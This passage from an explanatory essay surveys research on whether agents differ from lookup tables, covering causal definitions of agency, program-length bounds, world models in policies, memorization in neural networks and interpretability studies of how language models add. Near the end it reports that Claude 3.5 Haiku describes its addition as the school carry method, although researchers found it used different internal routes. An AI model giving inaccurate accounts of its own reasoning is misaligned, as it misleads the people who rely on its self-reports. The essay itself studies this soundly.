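The mouse's decision, D, affects its position, X, which affects whether it gets the cheese, U. Each variable has a mechanism, which determines how it depends on the variable before it. The mechanism for D is the mouse's decision rule, the mechanism for X is the chance of slipping, and the mechanism for U is the chance that the cheese is on the right. An arrow runs from each mechanism to its variable.

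The mouse is an agent because arrows also run from the other two mechanisms to its decision rule. Suppose an experimenter changes q to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. Going left now succeeds with probability 0.7, so the mouse starts going left. It would do the same if she changed only p, to 0.25, because it would then usually slide the wrong way. If she makes both changes, going right is best again.

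The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants. If she stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into a procedure that labels each variable as a decision, a goal or neither. They prove that the procedure labels variables correctly under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change.

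A table with one row, "go right", at first does as well as the mouse. When q changes to 0.1, the row stays the same and the success rate falls from 0.7 to 0.3. There is no arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the decision rule, so the finished table isn't an agent. But if a builder checks on the cheese and rewrites the row whenever another move would be better, she replaces "right" with "left", and the table and the builder together adapt.

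Adding one variable to the graph shows how much depends on where we draw the boundary. Let R be what the builder writes, so that the chain is

R → D → X → U.

The rule for choosing R changes with the cheese, while the rule for D is always to make the move written in the row. So R is a decision, and the table's move only carries it out. If we leave R out of the graph, the builder's work becomes part of the mechanism for D. That mechanism then responds to the cheese, so the procedure labels the table's move as a decision. Kenton and colleagues note that if the graph omits a real decision, the procedure may label that decision's effects as decisions, so its labels are meaningful only relative to a choice of variables.

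Whether Kenton and colleagues count a real machine as an agent also depends on where they draw the system's boundary. If someone converts a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat by itself isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is one. They say the same about programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. Once training ends and the policy is fixed, it generally won't adapt, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

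A bottle cap also belongs to a larger system that is an agent, because its manufacturer would make wider caps if bottles were wider. The cap itself doesn't adapt to a wider bottle, just as the rock doesn't adapt to a wider pipe, but the rock isn't part of such a system.

A table with enough rows doesn't need a builder, as with the taxi's rewired steering. Suppose it receives two extra inputs for whether p is above one half and whether q is. It then needs only four rows to go right if both are above one half or both are below, and left otherwise. This table changes direction when the cheese moves, just as the mouse does. It adapts its policy if "policy" means what it does under present conditions. If the policy is the whole four-row function, the table doesn't adapt it, but neither does a planner that takes its map as an input.

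Whether the system's boundary should include the builder depends on what we want to know. We should include her if we want to explain why the table contains the rows it does, even if she is no longer around. If we want to predict what a finished table will do, we should include her only if she is still around to change it.

### A table made by accident

An accidental table has no planner, builder or process of selection behind it. Suppose a computer fault writes twenty turns into a taxi's memory, and they all happen to be right. We can compare this table with an accidental planner, a working route-finding program written by a similar fault.

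| System | Its purpose, according to Millikan | What settled its turns | Agent, according to Kenton and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table that a planner filled in | Reaching the station | The planner, in advance | Only together with whatever would rebuild it |
| Accidental table | None | Chance | No |
| Accidental planner | None | Its own comparisons | Yes, if it learns about changes |

The accidental planner shows that the historical and causal-origin accounts can conflict. It has no purpose by Millikan's definition, yet it lists routes at junction 7 and keeps the shortest. It would be odd to deny that it is an optimizer because of how its code came about. So if purposes depend on history, a system can be an optimizer without having a purpose.

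The reverse can also happen. If the firm notices that the accidental table works and copies it into other taxis for that reason, the copies acquire the purpose of reaching the station, even though no person or program has ever compared two routes.

Yudkowsky and Block both discuss tables of this sort. At the end of his argument, Yudkowsky supposes that somebody draws, purely by chance, a table that writes philosophy papers. He thinks it wouldn't be conscious, because there must be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs, or else even a giant table would be conscious. This won't persuade anyone who doubts the conclusion, and one commenter replied that he had no problem with a conscious table. The argument also concerns how the table works rather than where it came from, so it applies equally to a table that somebody computed from a brain.

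Block says in a footnote that his conversation machine would be "just as unintelligent" if a cosmic accident had produced it. This seems to conflict with his remarks about Jones's pun, where he says we need a "partly etiological notion" of intelligent behaviour to distinguish a machine's own intelligence from that of its programmers. An etiological notion is one that depends on causes, so he appears to be saying that the table's origin matters. If it does, a table that nobody wrote might need to be judged differently.

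The conflict disappears if we distinguish the causes of a reply from the causes of the machine. Block means the causes of a reply, from when the judge's remark arrives to when the machine types its answer. He makes this clearer when he says that Dennett's amendment, which restricts how a system may process information, characterizes intelligence partly by its "internal etiology". An accidental table and a table that people wrote produce their replies by the same kind of lookup, so they have the same internal etiology and deserve the same verdict.

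In the footnote, Block also says that the programmers' intelligence explains why the machine appears intelligent despite its elementary processing, and that chance explains this if the machine is an accident. Similarly, one taxi's table gives good turns because of the planner and the other's does so by luck. Neither table is an optimizer at runtime, because neither compares anything.

A table's origin matters in practice when we haven't seen the whole table. Suppose we have checked ten of the twenty rows and found them all correct. If a planner filled in the table, the other ten are probably correct too. If a random fault did, each of the other rows still has a one in four chance of being right, and the chance that all ten are right is about one in a million.

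## What program length reveals about structure

We can't show from a program's answers alone that it isn't a lookup table, no matter how many we check, because somebody could have stored exactly those answers. We can do better if we also know the program's length. A program that adds 1 to its input has the same length whether we test it on one number or a billion, whereas a table needs an entry for every input it gets right. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (Harwood, 2025) turns this observation into a formula. Shieber had ruled out conversational tables because the universe is too small to hold them, but Harwood's limit is the length of the program being tested, which is usually far smaller than what the universe could hold.

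### The shortest possible table

Harwood counts a program as a lookup table if it stores a representation of every input-output pair and searches through them for the right one. The pairs don't have to be stored in full. If the inputs are a billion bits long, the program can store a short codeword for each and use a separate routine to translate. That routine adds to the program's length, so the whole program is at least as long as the table.

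If the program stores its codewords one after another, it must be able to tell where each one ends. A code is uniquely decodable if there is only one way to split up any run of its codewords. The codewords 0, 10 and 11 have this property, so 01011 can only mean 0, 10, 11. The codewords 0, 1 and 01 don't, because 01 could be one codeword or two. According to the Kraft–McMillan inequality, the codeword lengths lᵢ in any uniquely decodable code satisfy

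Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1.

The sum is ½ + ¼ + ¼ = 1 for the first code and ½ + ½ + ¼ = 1¼ for the second, which is more than the allowed 1. The codewords share this fixed total, and each extra bit of length halves a codeword's share.

Now suppose that the table has M entries, counting inputs and outputs together, and that the i-th distinct entry appears nᵢ times. Its length is

L = Σ nᵢ lᵢ.

The shortest table uses the whole budget, so the sum in the inequality is exactly 1. Making codeword i slightly longer adds to L in proportion to nᵢ, and frees some of the budget in proportion to 2^(−lᵢ). If the ratio between these two quantities differed from one codeword to another, we could shorten one, lengthen the other and save space overall. So at the minimum, nᵢ = c × 2^(−lᵢ), with the same c for every entry. Adding this up over all the entries gives M = c, and therefore

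lᵢ = log₂(M/nᵢ).

Common entries get short codewords and rare ones get long codewords. Writing pᵢ = nᵢ/M for the share of the table that entry i takes up, the shortest length is

L_min = M Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ) = M × H.

H is the entropy of the shares, which here means the average number of bits per entry. The formula often gives a fractional number of bits, and a real table then has to be slightly longer. If all the entries are different, every nᵢ is 1, and the table needs M log₂ M bits.

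### How many tests are enough

Suppose a program is 10,000 bits long, and we test it on inputs that all differ from each other and from the outputs. After 501 correct answers, a table would need 1,002 entries and at least 9,989 bits, so it could still fit. After 502, it would need 1,004 entries and at least 10,011 bits, so the program can't be a table in Harwood's sense.

A neural network with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 128 billion bits. M log₂ M exceeds this when M is about 4 billion, so we would need about 2 billion distinct input-output pairs. A computer could check that many sums, though nobody could check that many replies in a conversation. The threshold would be lower if a network can't use all 16 bits of every weight for storage.

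The method doesn't help when the table is short. Harwood notes that if a program handles only a few inputs, storing the answers may take less space than storing code to compute them. The taxi's twenty turns take up far less space than a route-finding program, so we couldn't infer which of the two a controller contains just from its being 1,000 bits long. But if a controller of that length can consult a map and always turns correctly in a town with 10,000 junctions, it can't be using a list of turns.

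### What the bound leaves open

The bound depends on what we count as a table. Suppose the 10,000-bit program answers yes-or-no questions, and half of the answers are yes. The two possible outputs get codewords of only two bits each, so ruling out Harwood's kind of table takes 792 tests instead of 502. But if the questions are numbered, the program doesn't have to store them. It can list the answers in order and look each one up by position, as in Yudkowsky's grid of products. The list needs only one bit per answer, so the program could hold nearly 10,000 answers.

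Harwood's definition excludes the bare list because the list doesn't store the inputs, but most people would surely call it a table. A commenter raised a similar problem with hash functions, which turn any input into a row number, and suggested that the number of different outputs would give a more reliable limit. Harwood agreed that this is the number that matters if we want to rule out tables in any part of the program. In the first example, where every output is different, leaving out the inputs roughly doubles the number of tests, from 502 to about 1,000.

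Many programs also combine computation with lookup. Harwood's example is a program that finds the last digit of a whole number and then looks up that digit's square in a list of ten. The program gives the right answer for every whole number, although the list never grows. Harwood counts it as computing the function because finding the last digit captures something about how the function works. The five-line program for square roots would count for the same reason, and so would nearly all real software.

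Another commenter described a program that can check answers but can only find them by trying one after another. To solve x³ + x = 1,010, for instance, it would try 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. This program is short and isn't a table, so it falls on the same side of the bound as a program that uses a formula. But it generates candidates and tests them, which makes it much closer to a planner. So we can't tell whether a program searches just by ruling out a table.

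We also can't tell from a program's length which function it computes. A short program that has added 1 correctly to thousands of numbers might do something else with numbers above a trillion. Harwood acknowledges this and claims only that such a program is not a table.

### Is computing a function just good compression?

One commenter doubted that the distinction was worth making. The commenter wrote that, for most practical purposes, calculating a function is just a very good way to compress its lookup table. On this view, the square-root program is a small file containing every table of square roots anyone could print.

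Harwood replied that the difference helps us predict behaviour. If two AI systems do equally well in training, one because it learned to compute the best strategy and the other because it stored a table, we should expect them to behave differently on inputs that weren't in their training. The commenter answered that we can test a black box very broadly, and that if two systems agree on every test we can think of, we are back to asking why anyone should care about the difference.

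Harwood conceded that two programs that agree on every possible input differ in little of interest. But he pointed out that a person doesn't contain a representation of everything she might see, and that there are more possible sentences than a language model has room to store. In such cases, a finite table must give a different answer from the full computation on some input, even if no one has found that input in testing.

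This seems to answer the objection for machines that could exist. It doesn't apply to a complete giant table, which has no missing inputs, and Harwood says he isn't concerned with the difference in that case. Block would be concerned, because he thinks the algorithm matters even when the behaviour is identical. Harwood also accepted the commenter's narrower point that knowing the specific algorithm is nearly always more useful than knowing that it isn't a table.

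### The agent structure problem

Researchers would like to conclude much more about a program's structure than that it is not a table. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* describes the question as whether systems that behave like agents must have an internal structure that makes them agentic. Garrabrant's conjecture is one version of the idea that they do. *Agent structure problem* calls the idea a "pre-formal conjecture", because nobody has yet defined its terms well enough to prove or refute it.

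*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) describes what an exact version might look like. Its working hypothesis, which is close to Garrabrant's, is that an agent has a model of the world that it updates from observations, a module that plans with this model, and a representation of its values.

To look for this structure, we start with a large class of policies. Unlike the policies defined earlier, these come with internal workings and a length, so a planner and its table twin are two separate members of the class. We run each policy in every one of a wide range of environments for t time steps, and give it an overall score, perf(π, t). We then keep only the policies that score at least r:

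{π : perf(π, t) ≥ r}.

The difficulty is that for every planner left in this set, there could be a table that does exactly as well. Altair therefore adds a limit on length:

{π : perf(π, t) ≥ r and len(π) ≤ n}.

The length limit n soon rules out tables with a row for every history, because they grow exponentially with t. Altair requires n to be at least the length of some policy that is an agent, so that the limit doesn't rule out every agent too.

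Finally, a function called struct gives each policy a degree of agent structure from 0 to 1. An ideal agent scores 1, and Altair suggests that a lookup table might score 0. The hope is to find a function ε with

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)

for every policy that remains, where δ is how far the policy may fall short of ideal performance. Ideally, ε would shrink towards zero as the policies run for longer and have to meet a higher standard. If you told Altair how long a machine learning model was, how long it had run and how well it had done, the theorem would then give the least amount of agent structure that it could have. Altair would find a disproof equally exciting.

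This account of agents is structural because it gives tables a score of 0, so the planner and its twin get opposite scores by definition. The length limit has to link structure to behaviour. Altair expects that if a shorter policy does as well as the table, "the structure of the compression becomes the structure of the shorter policy".

That structure may not be an agent's. In the game with 21 matches, the shortest perfect player probably divides by four, without any planning. Altair gives a similar example in which every environment is a maze without loops. A short policy that follows the left-hand wall will always reach the end, but it is nothing like an agent. Altair's solution is to require a diverse set of environments, so that no simple trick works in all of them. How diverse they need to be is a large part of the unsolved problem.

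Altair also mentions a way to exclude tables without measuring length. If we keep adding environments, a finite table will eventually lack the rows it needs and fail.

### Tables in a growing world

A later post, *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, proves a small theorem along these lines. It considers a sequence of environments E₁, E₂, E₃, …, each of which contains the previous one and adds new states around it. Each environment has a finite set of goals, and these sets grow in the same way. A policy's performance in an environment is the sum of its chances of success over every combination of a starting state and a goal. Its robustness is how fast this sum grows as the environments get larger.

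A lookup table policy has a finite list of inputs with an action for each, and one default action for everything else. Each input includes the starting state, the goal and the history so far. Suppose a taxi has a table of this kind, with a million rows and "turn left" as its default, and the town keeps adding suburbs. The rows mention only a limited number of starting points and destinations. On any other trip, the taxi never finds a matching row, so it turns left at every junction. If C is the number of combinations that the rows do mention, then

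perf(table, Eₘ) ≤ C + perf(always turn left, Eₘ).

C does not change as the town grows, so in the long run the table is no more robust than a policy of always turning left, however good its million rows are.

So a policy that is more robust than every policy of repeating a single action can't be a table of this kind. To study its structure, the post assumes that every policy runs on a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time and changes state at each symbol. Each state has an action attached, and the machine performs the action of the state it ends in.

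An automaton for a lookup table looks like a tree. Each listed input follows its own branch to a state with the right action, and all longer inputs end up in a single state that has the default action and that the machine never leaves. A policy that isn't a table must assign each of at least two actions to infinitely many inputs. If only one action had infinitely many inputs, we could make it the default and list the remaining inputs.

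For each of these two actions, some of the inputs that lead to it have more symbols than the automaton has states, so the automaton must enter some state twice while reading them. The path from that state back to itself is a loop, which the automaton could repeat any number of times and still finish with the same action. According to the post, the automaton therefore has at least two such loops, whereas a table's automaton loops only in its final state.

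The two loops in this last step may be the same loop. For example, a machine that tracks only whether its input has an odd or even number of symbols can have two states, each leading to the other and each with a different action, so that one loop serves both actions. Its structure still differs from a table's, because a table's machine doesn't keep switching between actions as the input gets longer.

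Such a loop means that the machine treats infinitely many inputs alike. The post describes this as taking advantage of a pattern, but says it is far from enough to make the policy an agent. Even the taxi's original twenty-row table has this property, since one row gives the same turn for all of the infinitely many histories that end at junction 7. By the post's definition, that table isn't a lookup table policy. The theorem excludes only tables that list whole histories, and doesn't show that the remaining policies contain anything like a planner, a map or a goal.

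Its premise also cannot be verified by observation, because that would require measuring how a policy's performance grows over an endless series of larger environments. Harwood's argument requires only a finite number of tests and the length of the program.

### Finding a world model in a policy

A third result concerns an agent's model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals, we can use its policy to work out how its environment behaves.

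They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that every state is reachable from every other. The chance that action a in state s leads to state s′ never changes, and a world model is an estimate of all these chances. The agent receives a goal and chooses actions without randomness. A goal can be a single state to reach or a sequence of sub-goals, and it can include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

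For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, a condition called the regret bound. If δ is 0.5 and the best agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this one must succeed at least 40 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues make no assumptions about how the agent works or how it was trained.

An experimenter can recover the model by giving the agent carefully chosen alternatives. Suppose junction 7 is icy, and a taxi that tries to turn left there skids 30 per cent of the time. The experimenter doesn't know this figure, and gives the taxi's controller a goal it can meet in two ways. The taxi can turn left now and then skid at most k times in 100 later attempts at the left turn, or it can turn right now and then skid more than k times in those attempts. The controller can't influence the skids, so it can only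 improve its chances by choosing the first turn that goes with the more likely outcome.

If k is 0, the controller should turn right, since at least one skid is almost certain. The experimenter then raises k. At k = 29, there is a 54 per cent chance of more than 29 skids, so the best first move is still to turn right. At k = 30, there is a 55 per cent chance of at most 30 skids, so the best first move is to turn left. The experimenter can tell from this switch that the taxi skids about 30 times in 100. She only needs to see the first turn for each value of k she tries, and by halving the range each time she can find the switch with about seven questions.

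A controller that isn't perfect may switch too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that if p is the true probability, the estimate is never wrong by more than

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

A goal with a hundred attempts has depth 201, because each attempt has two sub-goals and the first turn adds one more. For p = 0.3, the error is at most 0.046 if δ is 0 and 0.065 if δ is 0.5. So even an agent that often fails must carry fairly accurate information if it can handle deep enough goals. It may still be badly wrong about the relative likelihood of very rare events.

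The result doesn't hold for agents whose goals concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues show that even a perfect agent of this kind has a policy that puts no limits on the probabilities. For example, if all actions have the same effects, every choice is equally good, whatever those effects are.

The good regulator theorem of 1970 is an older claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem's "model" is just a deterministic policy, which could perform the same action in every state. A table with "go right" in every row would count as a model. Under their own theorem, the policy must contain enough information to predict what the environment will do.

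They also tested a simpler version of their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on 500 to 10,000 random steps. With a depth setting of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the regret bound. But the agents were built to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment tests whether the method can recover an existing model, not whether other kinds of agent acquire one.

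### Would a table contain a world model?

A table indexed by its goal can satisfy the theorem. The best action depends only on the present state and what remains of the goal, so the table's rows don't have to list whole histories. With finitely many states and a limit on depth, there are finitely many combinations of the two, so a builder could in principle run a perfect planner on each and store the results. The finished table would have a δ of 0. The experimenter's method uses only the policy, so it would give her the same estimate for the table as for the planner.

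The table therefore contains a world model in the sense that Richens and colleagues define, although it predicts nothing at runtime. The chance of skidding is encoded across the rows for junction 7, which have "turn right" for every k up to 29 and "turn left" from 30 onwards. The theorem covers the information that a policy holds but not the computation that produces its actions, and Richens and colleagues accept this kind of limit. They say that it proves that a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses one to plan, and they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

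The paper says that such an agent "must have learned" its model, which is more than its proof shows. The finished table didn't learn anything, because the planner that filled it in already had the probabilities. A table filled in at random would hold the same information if its rows happened to match.

The theorem covers only environments that the agent can observe completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to environments that the agent can observe only partly.

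Length becomes relevant again if we try to shrink the table. The rows for junction 7 contain 101 turns, one for each k from 0 to 100, but we can compress them by storing only the value of k at which "right" changes to "left". That value is 30, and dividing it by 100 gives the chance of skidding. So in this case, the compressed table contains an explicit piece of a world model, as Altair might hope. But the shorter program only compares k with 30 and returns a turn, so it still doesn't plan anything.

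## Memorization and generalization in trained networks

We need measurements to find out how closely a trained neural network resembles a lookup table, because training produces neither a list of rows nor a readable set of instructions. We can compare the number of bits the network can store with the number a table of its answers would need. We can change one part of the network and count how many answers change, since each row of a table affects only one. We can also test the network on inputs that weren't in the training data, since a table of that data would have no row for them.

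### Networks that memorize

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that ordinary neural networks can act as lookup tables. The researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and lorries. They then gave every training picture a random label and trained the same networks again with the same settings. No rule connects the pictures to random labels, so a network can get them right only by memorizing them.

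The networks easily fit the random labels. One with 1.65 million parameters matched every training label, whether it was trained on the true labels or the random ones. On new pictures, it was right 86 per cent of the time after training on the true labels, but only 10 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, after training on the random ones. Another network memorized 95 per cent of about a million random labels on ImageNet, a collection of pictures with 1,000 classes.

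Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels for n pictures, where d is the number of values that describe a picture. The network uses d parameters to combine those values into a single number that is different for every picture, then uses one threshold and one weight for each picture. This is close to a lookup table with two parameters per row. For the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR10, the network needs just over 100,000 parameters.

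We can't tell from the classifier's size whether it memorized the true labels. The 50,000 labels take up only about 166,000 bits, which a network with 1.65 million parameters can easily store. The classifier's success with new pictures shows that it did more than store the labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and their accuracy on new pictures fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. So a single network can use a pattern where there is one and memorize the exceptions.

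It is not obvious why networks generalize when they could simply memorize. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the random-label results undermine the traditional explanation, which was that a model generalizes if it comes from a class too simple to fit arbitrary data. The networks generalize well even though their class is not that simple. A penalty for large weights doesn't explain it either. The network that got 86 per cent of the new pictures right was trained without one, and adding one made almost no difference.

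### From memorizing to computing

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that switched from memorizing answers to computing them. Its task was addition that wraps round, as on a clock, where five hours after nine is two, but with 113 in place of 12, so that 100 + 50 is 37. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, and the network, a small transformer (the kind of network behind language models), trained on 30 per cent of them. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose quickly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call such a delayed jump "grokking".

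Nanda and colleagues worked out how the final network adds. It turns each number a into two values, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle, like the tip of a clock hand, and adding 1 to a moves the hand by k/113 of a turn. To add b, the network combines the two sets of coordinates:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

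sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

The hand has now moved by both amounts. The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

Subtracting c turns the hand back. If c is the correct answer, the hand ends up where it started, and the score is 1, the highest possible.

With only one value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as well as the correct one. If k is 14, an answer that is 8 too high leaves the hand 112/113 of a turn from the start, which is nearly a full turn, so it scores 0.998. The network avoids this problem by adding up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer that is 8 too high would score about 1.4.

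Several kinds of evidence supported this explanation. The network's internal activity rises and falls in regular waves as the inputs increase. Of its 512 neurons, units that each output one number, 433 mostly follow waves with a single value of k. A sum of the five cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. Because a formula can fit a network's behaviour without describing how it works, Nanda and colleagues also altered the network. Removing any one of the five waves from its output made the network perform much worse, and removing everything except the five reduced its loss by 70 per cent.

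They applied the same two operations to earlier versions of the network. For the first 1,400 passes, the network was memorizing and did not use the five waves. Over the next 8,000, it relied on them more and more for the training pairs, although its accuracy on other pairs stayed low. The network had therefore learned the method well before anyone could have noticed from its answers. After that, the penalty for large weights gradually removed the memorized answers, since the trigonometric method needs smaller weights, and accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply. Without this penalty or something similar, the networks never switched from memorization to the trigonometric method. With enough training data, accuracy on the other pairs rose without a delay.

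A table of all 12,769 answers would take about 87,000 bits, and the network has over 200,000 weights, so Harwood's bound on program length cannot rule out a table here. A network can compute a function even when it has room to store all the answers. It can do so without planning, by applying a formula to each input, as the program that averages three numbers does.

Training can find solutions other than the circle. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies circular representations in a simpler, two-layer network, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings has led to different circuits for the same task. A circuit here is the set of connected parts a network uses for a particular job.

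### How much a language model can store

It is harder to separate memory from generalization in a language model. One that correctly gives 2¹⁰⁰ as a 31-digit number may have seen the answer in training or may have worked it out. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memory by compression. If x is some data and θ a trained model, then

memorization = H(x) − H(x | θ),

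where H(x) is the number of bits needed to describe the data, and H(x | θ) is the number needed by someone who can use the model's predictions. For ordinary text, they also subtract whatever a reference model, trained on much more text, could have predicted. This leaves the information that the model has about its particular training passages.

Morris and colleagues measured how much small models can memorize by training them on random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token was drawn from a list of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits and each sequence carried 704. The sequences had no patterns, so a model could help encode them in fewer bits only by memorizing them. As the number of sequences grew, the total number of bits saved rose and then levelled off, at about 25 million bits for a model with 6.86 million parameters. That is equivalent to roughly 36,000 sequences. The models stored an average of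 3.5 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.8 at 32-bit precision, so doubling the precision added little storage.

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with real text. With small datasets, the models memorized individual passages. Once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model stored less information about each passage and became better at predicting new text. The researchers suggest that a model that can't store every passage separately has to share information between passages, which leads to generalization. They also tested whether models would continue a passage word for word when given its first 32 tokens. Models trained on very small datasets always did this for their training passages. Models trained on the largest dataset did it no more often for training passages than for new ones, so their remaining successes came from prediction rather than memory.

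Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At their overall estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. That is too little for a complete table of its training text, though the model could still store some passages word for word. The estimate also lowers the number of input-output pairs that Harwood's method requires for testing a network of this size, from about 2 billion to half a billion. These figures are rough, because Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with at most 20 million parameters, and better training might fit more into each parameter.

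### Arithmetic by many small rules

An 8-billion-parameter model has enough capacity to memorize simple addition. There are 501,501 ordered pairs of whole numbers, counting zero, that add up to 1,000 or less. A list of their sums would take up about 5 million bits, a tiny fraction of what the model can hold. We have to examine the model's internals to find out whether it contains such a list.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, did this for four language models, concentrating on Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. They gave the model a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced one component's activity with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17. If the swap makes the answer 158 less likely, or 38 more likely, the component matters. They found a circuit that accounts for 96 per cent of the model's performance on these problems. In its later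 layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 per cent) were enough for each of the four arithmetic operations.

Most of these neurons follow narrow rules. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to features of a single input, such as whether the first number is even. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to such rules. Each rule makes the right answer only slightly more likely, but together they can single it out. Suppose one rule raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises those of numbers from 155 to 165. The only number whose score is raised by all three is 158.

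One experiment tested whether the rules produce the answers by switching off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems to which the rule applied, and fell less on other problems. Some accuracy remained because several unrelated rules support each answer.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the model uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorization. Each rule covers many problems, whereas an entry in a lookup table covers only one. For example, a rule for answers between 150 and 180 covers about 26,000 subtractions with numbers up to 1,000. The method taught in school never fails if one follows it correctly, but the model did make mistakes. On average, more rules applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave the correct answer slightly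 less support.

Nikankin and colleagues examined versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved earlier in training. The rules built up gradually, with no switch like the one in the modular addition network, and they were already the main source of correct answers in the earliest version that was good at arithmetic. The researchers acknowledge that people chose the categories of rule, which may not match the model's internal structure. They add that the results might differ for models that read numbers one digit at a time, since the models studied read 226 as a single token.

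In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three medium-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix, a curve like a spiral staircase. They propose that the models add by turning this helix, as the modular addition network turns its clock hands. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports that some layers estimate the size of the answer, while others determine details such as whether it is even.

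Nikankin and colleagues consider the wave account incomplete. The two accounts may be less different than they sound. A neuron that responds to every even number follows a wave that repeats every two numbers, and a rule about last digits repeats every ten. The main question is whether these pieces form a single procedure for adding or only contribute separately to the same answer.

### Tracing one sum

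A circuit can also contain small tables. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, traces how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The study describes the model in terms of features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can associate with something recognizable, such as a number that ends in 9.

The model computes 36 + 59 by two routes at once. On the approximate route, a feature for adding something near 57 helps activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which in turn activates a feature for sums near 92. On the exact route, features for a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answers 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

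The study calls the features in the middle of each route "lookup table features". A full table of last digits has only 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, and works for whole numbers of any size. Like Harwood's program with its list of ten squares, the circuit contains a small, fixed table but is not itself a lookup table.

The entry for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helps predict that an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes ended at minute 45. In a list of references, it helps predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

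The model can also use the results of these lookups in further steps. Given (4 + 5) × 3, it produces 27. The features for 4 + 5 normally push it towards answering 9, but when there is more to calculate, other parts of the network use the 9 as an intermediate result. The study doesn't explain how the model recognizes that a text calls for addition.

The model's explanation of how it adds is unreliable. When the researchers asked, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. People in its training data explain sums this way, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used this method. The same study reports evidence of planning in other tasks, but addition doesn't require planning.

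### A giant table of shallow circuits?

A post from March 2026, *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, applies a similar picture to everything large language models do. Its author would have predicted in 2019 that systems as capable as today's would be uncontrollable optimizers, tirelessly pursuing their goals. The post tries to explain why present models don't seem to behave like that.

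The post proposes that a model is an enormous collection of small circuits, with a simple process that selects which ones to use. The circuits overlap in the same weights, so their number can far exceed the network's width, and the output of one can serve as the input of another. They are shallow because a network can take only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces a token. It contains a fixed number of operations such as matrix multiplications, and the post estimates that a typical matrix multiplication in a version of GPT-3 takes 13 or 14 steps. This is how many rounds it takes to add about 12,000 numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on.

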